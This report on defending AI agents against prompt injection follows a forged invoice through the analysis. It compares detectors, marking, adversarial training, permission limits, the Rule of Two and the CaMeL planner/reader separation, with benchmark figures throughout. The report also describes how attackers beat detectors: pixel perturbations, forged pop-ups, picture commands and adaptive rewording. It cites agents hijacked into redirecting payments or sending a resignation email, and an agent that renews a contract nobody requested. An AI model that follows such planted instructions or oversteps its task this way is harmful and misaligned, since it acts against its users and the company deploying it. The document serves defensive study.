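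Cleaning has to leave ordinary words readable, so it doesn't remove the extra line on the invoice. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes a system that extracts the text from each picture, reads the metadata, checks small patches of the image for anomalies, and blurs or blacks out any patch with a low trust score. In the researchers' own test, it detected 94 percent of attacks, compared with 52 percent for keyword filtering. That figure is for the whole system, which also checks text and the model's output, so it doesn't show how much the blurring helps. Blurring could also hide information the agent needs, such as the total on an invoice.

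*Render Before Reading* proposes turning untrusted text into a picture before the model receives it. The models in that study were between 2 and 300 times less likely to act on instructions in an image than on the same instructions in text, even though they read the image perfectly. The method would not help with a scanned invoice, which is already a picture. The advantage also shrinks when attackers keep rewording their text, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues did.

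### Reading the words out of a picture

Many filters accept only text. To use one on images or sound, a company first extracts the words, using optical character recognition (OCR) for images and transcription for sound. A text filter could then find the planted line on the invoice, but it would miss a perturbation, which contains no words, and it might miss a forged dialog box, because the words on it may be harmless.

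Filters that use OCR to find written instructions in images would also miss commands conveyed only by pictures. In NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, models given a row of pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe wrote a program that prints "hello world". Other rows of pictures stood for commands to read or delete a file. Newer models can interpret such pictures because they convert images and text into the same kind of internal representation, without turning the image into text first.

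NVIDIA's demonstrations show that an empty OCR result does not prove a picture is harmless. However, NVIDIA gives no success rates, and a model that solves a picture puzzle presented on its own might not obey one it encounters during another task. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's output and, where necessary, asking for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions.

Extracting the text can also lose useful evidence. On one set of malicious pop-ups, the best single text detector caught about 1 percent, while GPT-4o caught 75 percent when given screenshots.

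### Detectors for injected instructions

That comparison comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, who tested 12 detectors on material from six published attacks on web agents. Some detectors were general models that answered yes or no when asked whether an input was malicious. Others were classifiers trained on examples. These are the results on screenshots for GPT-4o, the best single image detector, and for a combination that raised an alarm if any of five detectors did:

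| Attack | What the attacker changed | GPT-4o | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Visible pop-ups, emails and messages | 94% | 95% |
| WASP | Visible posts | 93% | 100% |
| EIA | Faint page elements | 78% | 84% |
| Pop-up | Visible pop-ups | 75% | 85% |
| WebInject | Pixels across the page | 0% | 13% |
| VWA-Adv | Pixels in a product photo | 0% | 12% |
| *False alarms on all honest images* | | *0.2%* | *14%* |

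The detectors caught most visible attacks but hardly any perturbations. Combining them raised the average catch rate from 38 to 50 percent but produced more than 60 times as many false alarms.

Detectors also depended heavily on familiar wording. One text classifier, trained on the WASP posts, caught 90 percent of them but nothing from any other attack. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the posts to remove explicit instructions, the share caught by a detector based on GPT-4o fell from 70 to 36 percent.

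A newer detector does better on pages like those it was trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 attacks, most of them from live websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. They gave each attacked page a twin that differed only in lacking the injection, then trained a small detector to minimise

½ [ ℓ(f(x⁺), attack) + ℓ(f(x⁻), honest) ] + λ · softplus( m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻) )

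Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its twin and f is the detector's score. The terms with ℓ penalise wrong answers on either page. The last term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that is small only when the attacked page scores well over m points higher than its twin. Because the twins share a topic and layout, the detector can't do well by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks.

In a test on screenshots, this detector caught about 93 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6 percent of harmless pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best general model in that test, caught about 83 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra only on text versions of the pages, where it wrongly flagged 14 to 15 percent of harmless ones.

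Models often followed injections that they could recognise as attacks. Chen and colleagues took cases where a model had followed an injection during a task and asked the same model about the page separately. In 74 percent of those cases, it flagged the page as an attack. This is a good argument for checking pages in a separate step, even with the same model.

AdaptiveVPI, the benchmark of fake pop-ups that look like routine notices, is harder for detectors. Three of the WAInjectBench detectors raised no alarms on it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed the most effective detector, described in *SnapGuard*, for agents that work from screenshots. It combines image statistics with phrases extracted by OCR, and it cut the rate of completed attacks on these agents from 92 to 24 percent. But nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity. After an attacker had up to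 ten tries at changing the pages, the rate rose back to 78 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack on those pages, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1 percent to 39 percent for agents that see only screenshots, and to 77 percent for agents that also use the page's code. A genuine session notice and a forged one can look identical in a screenshot, which doesn't show where the button leads, so more training on screenshots can't teach a detector to tell such notices apart.

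For sound, the checks on a model's attention and on a second speaker's voice are each limited to one kind of attack.

### A hundred honest documents for each attack

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95 percent of malicious documents and flags 1 percent of honest ones. A million documents would include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector would catch 95. It would also flag 1 percent of the 999,900 honest documents, or 9,999. **That is about 105 honest documents for each real attack caught.**

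In general, if q is the share of documents that are malicious, r the share of attacks caught and f the share of honest documents flagged:

honest documents flagged per attack caught = f(1 − q) / (r · q)

The table applies this to measured rates. The catch rates for the BrowseSafe++ detector and GPT-6 Astra follow from their published accuracy, because half the test pages contained attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Honest inputs flagged | False alarms per catch, 1 in 10,000 malicious | False alarms per catch, 1 in 100 malicious |
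|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 105 | 1 |
| GPT-4o on WAInjectBench images | 38% | 0.2% | 55 | 0.5 |
| BrowseSafe++ detector on screenshots | 93% | 6.1% | 655 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra on page code | 97% | 14.3% | 1,483 | 15 |
| Any of five detectors on WAInjectBench images | 50% | 13.8% | 2,778 | 28 |

GPT-4o raises the fewest false alarms per attack caught because it seldom raises an alarm, and it misses most of the attacks. The two benchmarks also contain different attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors.

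It is hard to establish how common malicious documents are in practice, but the pages collected for BrowseSafe++ give a hint. A browser agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that matched simple text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three models vote on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Only 5.3 percent of the roughly 1.09 million pages did. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

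The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comments on a page and the number of pages in a job. Liu and colleagues calculate that a set of text detectors with a 2.5 percent false alarm rate per comment would flag about 15.5 percent of unmanipulated pages, because pages had nearly seven comments on average. With a false alarm rate of 6.1 percent per page, an agent that visits 20 unmanipulated pages would have a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent.

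Whether this many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each alarm. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each flagged document, the detector in the first example requires about three and a half hours of work per attack caught. That work costs much less than losing 4,800 euros, provided the clerk still notices the attack after checking a hundred harmless documents. False alarms would be much harder to tolerate in a browser agent that stops at every alarm.

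### Marking untrusted content

Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses markers to separate outside content from the user's request and tells the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Neither method blocks anything, so neither produces alarms to check.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested both filters and training in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both methods.

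Marking is less precise for images and recordings than for text. A marker can show where a picture starts and ends, but a screenshot may contain the user's own email next to a stranger's advertisement, and a recording may contain both the clerk and somebody behind her. To mark only the untrusted part, the software would first have to identify it.

Written warnings didn't help in AdaptiveVPI. For agents that use both screenshots and the page's code, the rate of completed attacks was 89 to 94 percent with three published warnings, compared with 89 percent without a defence. Worked examples of refusing an attack did more for agents that see only screenshots, lowering the rate from 92 to 37 percent, but it rose to 70 percent after the attacker adapted.

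### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Model makers can train models on documents that contain planted instructions, teaching them to ignore those instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested two models trained to resist such attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2 percent of the time on a fixed benchmark, but adapted attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. The other model, StruQ, failed in every case they tried.

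OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a process that keeps producing new training material. An attacker model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the browser agent would react, and revises its attempt. The attacker model can also use the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't see. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work. In one of them, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much each round helps.

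Training can also make an agent less useful. An invoice is a request for money, so an agent that ignored every request in a document couldn't do its job. The clerk who asks the agent to take any steps a voice message requires is deliberately telling it to follow instructions in the recording. The model has to learn which requests to follow, and that often depends on who is making them.

A model trained to resist manipulated text may not resist manipulated images or sound. Nasr and colleagues point out that earlier work on image classifiers found a similar limit. Training classifiers on a fixed set of perturbations did not protect them against new ones. It helped only when researchers kept computing new perturbations throughout training, and only against the kinds they included.

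Models differ greatly in how well they resist injections. In BrowseSafe++, attackers who had up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 31 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent with GPT-5.5 and 95 percent with Kimi K2. When the attack had to change something, such as a file or a message, the rates were 8, 29 and 91 percent. The benchmark doesn't show how much of this difference is due to training against injections, but the difference matters to a company choosing a model for its invoice agent, whatever the cause.

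### Attackers who know the defence

The tests of marking and training were part of a larger study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Of the four detectors tested, three failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. In a public competition with over 500 participants, people collectively beat every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time on the same subset.

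These tests used text, and two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests the automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score. The results therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. The closest equivalent for images is AdaptiveVPI, where the high success rates were against an agent built on a small open model.

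### Do layers make attacks more expensive?

The usual reply is that even a beatable filter is worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can block unsophisticated attacks.

BrowseSafe++ suggests that many real attacks are unsophisticated. Injections from its collection, replayed unchanged, succeeded on only 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks across seven agents. An attacker who pastes the same text on thousands of pages would rarely succeed against these agents, and even less often if a detector screened the pages first. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate of persistent attackers, but it remained at least 50 percent against Claude Opus 4.6.

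David C expects attackers to need repeated attempts to refine their attacks, so a company that logs failed tool calls might notice an attack early. This works only if the attacker practises on the company's own system.

The extra effort may be small for an attacker with a particular target. In AdaptiveVPI, the model that adapted the attacks had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The successful pages worked 84 to 95 percent of the time on two other models with the same defences. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several guardrails, and say that adding more detectors does not fix the underlying problem.

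None of these studies estimates the cost of the extra work. Their results support using filters against mass attacks, but give much less reason to rely on them against someone who wants to redirect a large payment. Layered defenses also have to cover every route into the agent, since a model may resist instructions that arrive by one route and follow those that arrive by another, as DeepSeek did in *Kill-Chain Canaries*.

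### Can anyone solve this inside the model?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both said that a complete solution to prompt injection was unlikely. David C, writing for the centre, argued that detection, marking and training all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. He recommended caution about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and about any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection. He wrote that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

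OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes people will eventually trust an agent as they would a security-conscious colleague. To earn that trust, it plans to find attacks before outsiders do, train against them, and strengthen the safeguards around the model. David C puts more weight on safeguards that do not depend on a language model and limit what the system can do.

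The comparison with scams is reasonable, but it understates the risk with agents. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, while a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

Some later results are more hopeful, notably Anthropic's report of no successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 5. The adaptive tests in BrowseSafe++ and AdaptiveVPI did not include Opus 5, so they don't contradict this. But Nasr and colleagues point out that an experiment that fails to break a defence does not prove it robust.

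## How much does limiting an agent's tools and permissions help?

Filters and training are meant to keep the model from following the extra line on the invoice. Limits on tools and permissions still work if the model follows it, because ordinary code outside the model enforces them. If the model attempts a forbidden payment, the payment system rejects it.

Limiting an agent's tools and permissions follows a security principle called *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its current task. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes access in current agent systems as all or nothing. For example, a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar must give it the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read and change every other event.

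### Tools, arguments, data, time and authority

The simplest limit is on which tools the agent has. If the invoice agent never needs to change a supplier's bank details, it shouldn't have a tool for that. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, names unneeded functions, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as root causes of harm from agents (*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*).

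Even a tool the agent needs can do harm if the model fills in the wrong *arguments*, such as the amount or the account. Software can check these before the tool runs, as Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends.

Limits on *data* determine which records a tool can reach and what it can do with them. OWASP warns about tools meant only for reading a database that connect through an account with the right to change and delete records. In AC4A, a permission combines an action with a set of resources, such as "read" with the calendar events of 15 October 2026. When the agent requests something, the software subtracts what the agent's permissions cover from what the request needs:

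remaining = needed − granted

It allows the request only if nothing remains. It does this separately for each action, so permission to read October's events doesn't allow deleting them.

Access should also be temporary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource. It warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a credential it already holds, and that cancelling the credential doesn't stop work already under way. A company that discovers an attack therefore has to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

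The last limit concerns *authority*, or whom the agent acts for. If a clerk can't approve payments above 10,000 euros, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to either. OWASP describes a tool with the same fault as Hardy's compiler. It is meant to read only one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

Other controls limit the damage whichever tool the agent uses. A sandbox isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the machine. A network allow-list limits the addresses the agent's software can connect to, but its protection depends on which addresses are listed and which kinds of traffic it covers. Salesforce enforced an allow-list after ForcedLeak, but later attacks still got data out by email and DNS.

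A spending limit needs to cap the total as well as each payment. Otherwise an agent limited to 5,000 euros per payment can pay 5,000 euros ten times. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which here means inside the payment system.

### The invoice agent with less access

Suppose the company has ordered paper for up to 5,000 euros, and the genuine invoice is for 4,800. The company could give the agent broad access or only what it needs for this invoice:

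| | Broad access | Access for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up suppliers, change bank details, schedule payments, send email | The same, without changing bank details |
| Arguments | Any account, amount or email recipient | The account on file, up to 5,000 euros in total; the email address on file |
| Data | All supplier records | The paper merchant's record and order |
| Time | A permanent password | A credential that expires when the job ends |
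| Authority | The department's shared account | The agent's own account, within the limits of a named clerk |

The next table shows what an attacker could still achieve with the manipulated invoice if the model followed every instruction on it. The middle column shows the result when only one tool is removed.

| Instruction on the invoice | Broad access | Bank-details tool removed | Access for this invoice |
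|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the merchant's account on file | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay an account printed on the invoice | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Pay the merchant 48,000 euros | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Pay the merchant 5,000 euros | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Email the supplier list to a stranger | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

**Removing the bank-details tool stops the theft only if the payment tool also rejects account numbers supplied by the model.** The invoice agent's payment tool accepts an account number as an argument, so the attacker could have the agent pay the new account directly, without changing the supplier record. A safer tool would accept only a supplier number and look up the account itself.

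Even the narrow version can pay 200 euros too much. The excess goes to the real merchant, so an outside forger gains nothing unless he can also collect the refund. A dishonest merchant would keep the money. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible once all controls are in force. For this invoice, it is 200 euros and whatever the agent could reveal from one supplier's record. A forger who controls the merchant's mailbox would receive any email the agent sends to the address on file.

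These limits have to come from the company's own records. If the model reads an order number off the invoice and the software grants access to that order, a forger can put the number of a larger order on the invoice.

OpenAI gives an example that might get past every limit in the table. An invoice agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient" and accept that it can ensure only that an action is permitted, not that it is the right one.

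### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test, partly inspired by Willison's writing on the same problem. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate with the outside.

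A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context window, the input the model works from. If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent should have supervision, such as a person's approval.

The invoice agent has all three, so the company would have to remove one. Removing A would mean accepting invoices only from trusted senders, which doesn't help if the forger is using the merchant's own mailbox. Without B, the agent couldn't check the merchant's account or order. Removing C is the most practical option. The agent would read invoices and prepare payments, and a person would release them.

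Meta's own examples are less strict than this. Meta treats an email agent as lacking C if the agent can send new messages only to trusted recipients. By the same reasoning, an agent that can pay only accounts on file might also count as lacking C, though it could still pay the wrong amount.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels any two of the properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". "Safe" is too strong, because an agent with any two can still do harm. An agent with A and C but no private data can follow a planted instruction to send phishing messages or delete a public page. An agent with A and B can wrongly tell the clerk that the merchant has changed banks, and she may then make the payment herself. An agent with B and C can misread 4,800 as 48,000 even when nobody has attacked it.

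An attack can also be split across two sessions that each pass the test. In the first, the agent has no access to anything sensitive, but it reads the invoice and writes a summary to a shared file. In the second, it treats the file as internal and makes the payment described in the summary. To prevent this, the company has to track where the contents of its files came from.

Meta concedes much of this. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not to prevent the agent's own mistakes or misleading answers. It also says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule is most useful when a company is first deciding whether an agent should run unsupervised. It doesn't help the company decide how large a payment the agent may make.

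### Which websites Chrome's agent may use

A browser agent may have access to every site where the user is logged in, so Google limits which sites it can use for a given task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that keeps two lists for each session. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, and on read-writable sites it can also click and type. (The lists contain *origins*, the units that the same-origin policy keeps apart.)

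In the full design, the model receives nothing from a site on neither list, even when that site is embedded in a page it is reading, so an advertisement from an unrelated company would never reach the model. Data from the readable sites can go only to the writable ones, which limits where a hijacked agent can send it.

A separate component, the gating function, decides which sites the task needs. The agent's main model can propose a new site but can't add it to a list itself. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so instructions on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Chrome also restricts the web addresses the model can write to known public ones, to prevent leaks like EchoLeak's.

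Before each action by Chrome's agent, another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action. CaMeL, a research design that keeps decisions apart from untrusted content, partly inspired this restriction. Chrome also asks for confirmation before certain sensitive steps, such as opening a banking site.

Limiting which sites an agent can visit should block Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas, because signing up for a newsletter doesn't require WhatsApp. It probably wouldn't stop the purchase through Amazon's shopping assistant, because the task already required Amazon. Webmail has a similar weakness, because if the task requires the clerk's inbox, the agent can read the forger's email and send a reply without leaving a permitted site.

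Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list, and said it would adjust the system as it learned how the limits affected users' tasks. If Chrome was not yet hiding embedded sites from the model, that would explain why the browser met the preconditions for Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, although their study did not establish the cause.

In an undated description for business customers, Google Cloud says the "auto browse" feature includes the critic and restricts the agent to origins relevant to the immediate task. It is unclear whether Chrome now also enforces the separate read-only list. Parker reports no attack success rates, so outsiders can assess the design but not how well it stops attacks.

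### Why clicks are hard to govern

A rule can check a call to the payment tool because the call includes the account, amount and date. A computer-use agent's action may be just a click at (865, 538), and those coordinates don't show whether the click pays an invoice, resets a password or does nothing. Typed text has the same problem, since "4800" could be an amount or a reference number, depending on the field.

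*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise argues that existing policy systems work for agents whose tools have clearly defined meanings but don't suit some others, especially those that operate computers, browsers and phones. It also argues that it is unclear who would write the policy, because the user who types a request may have no security expertise and no developer knows in advance what access the task will need. It suggests inferring the policy from the user's request or having a company's administrators write one.

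AC4A has each website declare which parts of its pages correspond to which resources. The software then checks the agent's permissions before the agent uses those parts. This depends on websites doing the extra work correctly.

### Looking up what a click will do

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a system that identifies what is under an agent's click before allowing it. On Android, CSAgent finds the element at the agent's coordinates in the phone's own list of on-screen elements, then looks up the function that element triggers in the app's code.

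Each function that could do harm has a set of rules for each purpose a user might have. CSAgent permits function f for purpose i only if

every rule in P(f, i) is satisfied

For example, if the user asked the agent to clear out temporary files, it can delete only files that are in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asked it to delete one particular file, it can delete that file only if the request named it.

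A language model writes the rules in advance from the app's documentation or source code, so developers can review them and every user gets the same ones. When a model repeatedly generated rules for the same functions, the results were only about 76 percent similar, even with the randomness setting at zero. The Android apps in the tests had an average of about 150 sets of rules each.

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36 percent of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 9.33 percent on average. The blocking rate comes from three benchmarks, of which only AgentDojo used prompt injections. For the other two, the researchers paired user requests with actions that did not fit them. CSAgent let through 0.11 percent of these actions on the command-line benchmark and 1.21 percent on the Android benchmark.

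The researchers also averaged the three benchmarks with a geometric mean, which makes the result look better than the ordinary average of 98.9 percent. On AgentDojo, more than half of the attacks failed even without CSAgent. CSAgent reduced the number of successful attacks by about 96 percent compared with the undefended agent.

AgentDojo tests agents that use tool calls, not clicks, in four simulated settings. These are the results without and with CSAgent:

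| Setting | Attacks that succeeded: without | Attacks that succeeded: with | Tasks completed under attack: without | Tasks completed under attack: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 45.1% | 0% | 59.7% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 85.7% | 0% | 64.8% | 18.1% |
| Travel | 51.4% | 7.9% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Workspace | 6.4% | 0% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| *Average* | *47.2%* | *2.0%* | *53.8%* | *35.5%* |

The security gain is large, but so is the drop in completed tasks. The agent completed about a third fewer tasks on average, and nearly three quarters fewer on Slack. The average is lower than the Slack figure because the loss on the other two benchmarks was under 5 percent.

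Gong and colleagues attribute most of the loss to treating the web and email as untrusted. CSAgent blocked actions that depended on information from those sources and asked the user to confirm them. The tests ended a task at the first block, whereas a real user could have let some tasks continue. This is still a serious problem for the invoice agent, because its whole job is acting on email. The researchers treated local files as trusted, so a forged invoice might pass more easily once somebody had saved it to a folder.

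The paper includes a proof that CSAgent never lets an unsafe action run, but the proof assumes that any action that satisfies the rules is safe. The researchers say fully correct and complete rules are unrealistic. The first set of rules missed some of the simulated attacks. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked them all, but blocking attacks that developers have already examined is weak evidence that it would block new ones.

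None of the security tests measured live attacks through manipulated images. The method should still help against them, because it checks the proposed action rather than the image that led to it. It would be harder to use on programs whose source code is unavailable, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge could hold back adoption.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP's guidance for agents goes further than least privilege. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it introduces a principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an agent with permission to schedule payments might still have to stop after preparing one. The list, which OWASP (2025) published in December, includes misused tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and hijacked goals, which OWASP illustrates with EchoLeak.

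SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP has also moved excessive agency from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026 on its separate list of risks for language model applications. The change shows that OWASP is more concerned about the problem, but it doesn't measure how many agents have it.

NIST has so far mostly collected advice on agents. Its January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026) noted that some organisations already applied least privilege and zero trust, an approach that checks each request instead of trusting whatever is inside the company's network. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reviewed the responses and found that least privilege, isolation and controls on running agents were the most common recommendations. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the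 Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

NIST is also adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which had "AI" in its name until October 2026. NIST still lists the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals, so a company can't yet get a finished NIST checklist for its invoice agent.

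There is little evidence on how many deployed agents have more access than they need. TechRepublic says many inherit the credentials of a person or a system, but gives no percentage. Sharma and Grossman's description of all-or-nothing access suggests the problem is common, but they did not survey companies. A company can more easily check its own agents. OpenAI advises keeping an inventory of what each agent can access and do. Comparing that inventory with a few months of logs would show which permissions the agent has not used in that period.

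## Can the part that decides be kept apart from the part that reads untrusted content?

Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the invoice agent can do, but the model that reads the invoice still chooses among the remaining actions. A more ambitious approach is to have one model read the invoice and a separate model, which never receives it, make the decisions. A planted instruction would then reach only the first model, which has no tools.

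### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant with two language models. The *privileged* model, or planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model, or reader, processes emails, webpages and other untrusted content, and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

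Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. When the planner requests a summary of VAR1, the controller gives the email to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2 and notifies the planner only that it is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to display VAR2. Because the planner handles both texts only by name, a command in the email can't influence it. The controller may pass the reader's answer directly to the planner only if it can verify the answer, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

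Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection.

It also had a flaw that he learned of only later. If the user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the reader has to extract the address. Someone who has tampered with the notes can make the reader return a different address. The planner then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it chose the correct document and tool.

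### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) identified this flaw and introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, before any untrusted content arrives.
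2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter asks the reader, which has to return it in a set form, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. It also tracks which values the program computed from which others.
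4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

In the example with Bob, a policy might allow emails only to trusted addresses. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter would either refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

### The invoice with a fixed plan

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the paper merchant's latest invoice. The planner writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the reader extract the amount and the account number, schedules the payment and sends a confirmation. The extra line on the invoice reaches only the reader. The program has no step that changes bank details, and the reader can't add one. Even if the reader follows the instruction in that line, it can only return a wrong value.

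A wrong value may be all the forger needs. If the program takes the account number from the invoice, the forger can print his own number there and receive the 4,800 euros without planting any instruction. **A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding a step, but not from supplying false data to a step that is already there.**

The policy has to catch the false data. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking plans before they run, give a rule that fits this case. In words, it is:

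at every point in every run: if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or if the program computed it from a tainted value. To satisfy the first half of the rule, the program would have to take the account from the company's own supplier record. The second half would block honest payments too, because the exact amount owed appears only on the invoice. The company would need a looser version, such as one that accepts an amount from the invoice if it doesn't exceed the order.

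Taint can also spread further than the company wants. If the program finds the supplier record by a name on the invoice, a strict tracker may treat the account in that record as tainted. It helps if the clerk names the supplier in her request, because the lookup then doesn't depend on the invoice.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines *control-flow integrity* as keeping an agent's tool calls within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still decide which of the program's existing branches runs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter property, *data-flow integrity*, under which untrusted data may neither choose the branch nor set any argument that matters for security. Separating the planner from the reader provides only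 control-flow integrity, and CaMeL relies on its policies for data-flow integrity.

### How many tasks does the separation cost?

According to a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's. Two later reruns support the claim about security but not the one about performance:

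| System and rerun | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| CaMeL, in *Kairos* (2026) | 0.4% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| No defence, in *Kairos* | 28.3% | 87.0% | 72.0% |

In *Kairos*, CaMeL ran with its policies switched on and completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Both papers present rival systems that completed more tasks than CaMeL, so the researchers had little reason to tune it. If a task failed only because a policy blocked a call, a real user could have rescued it by approving the call. Still, two independent reruns with similar results are good evidence that CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

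A low attack success rate means little without the number of completed tasks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a simple filter on the agent's tools also stopped every attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks, but the agent completed only 25 percent of its tasks.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a clerk asks the agent to take whatever steps a supplier's voice message requires, the planner can't write the program without the contents of the message, and giving it those contents would break the separation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts such limits on what agents can do. It proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper says general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, and recommends building agents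 for narrower jobs.

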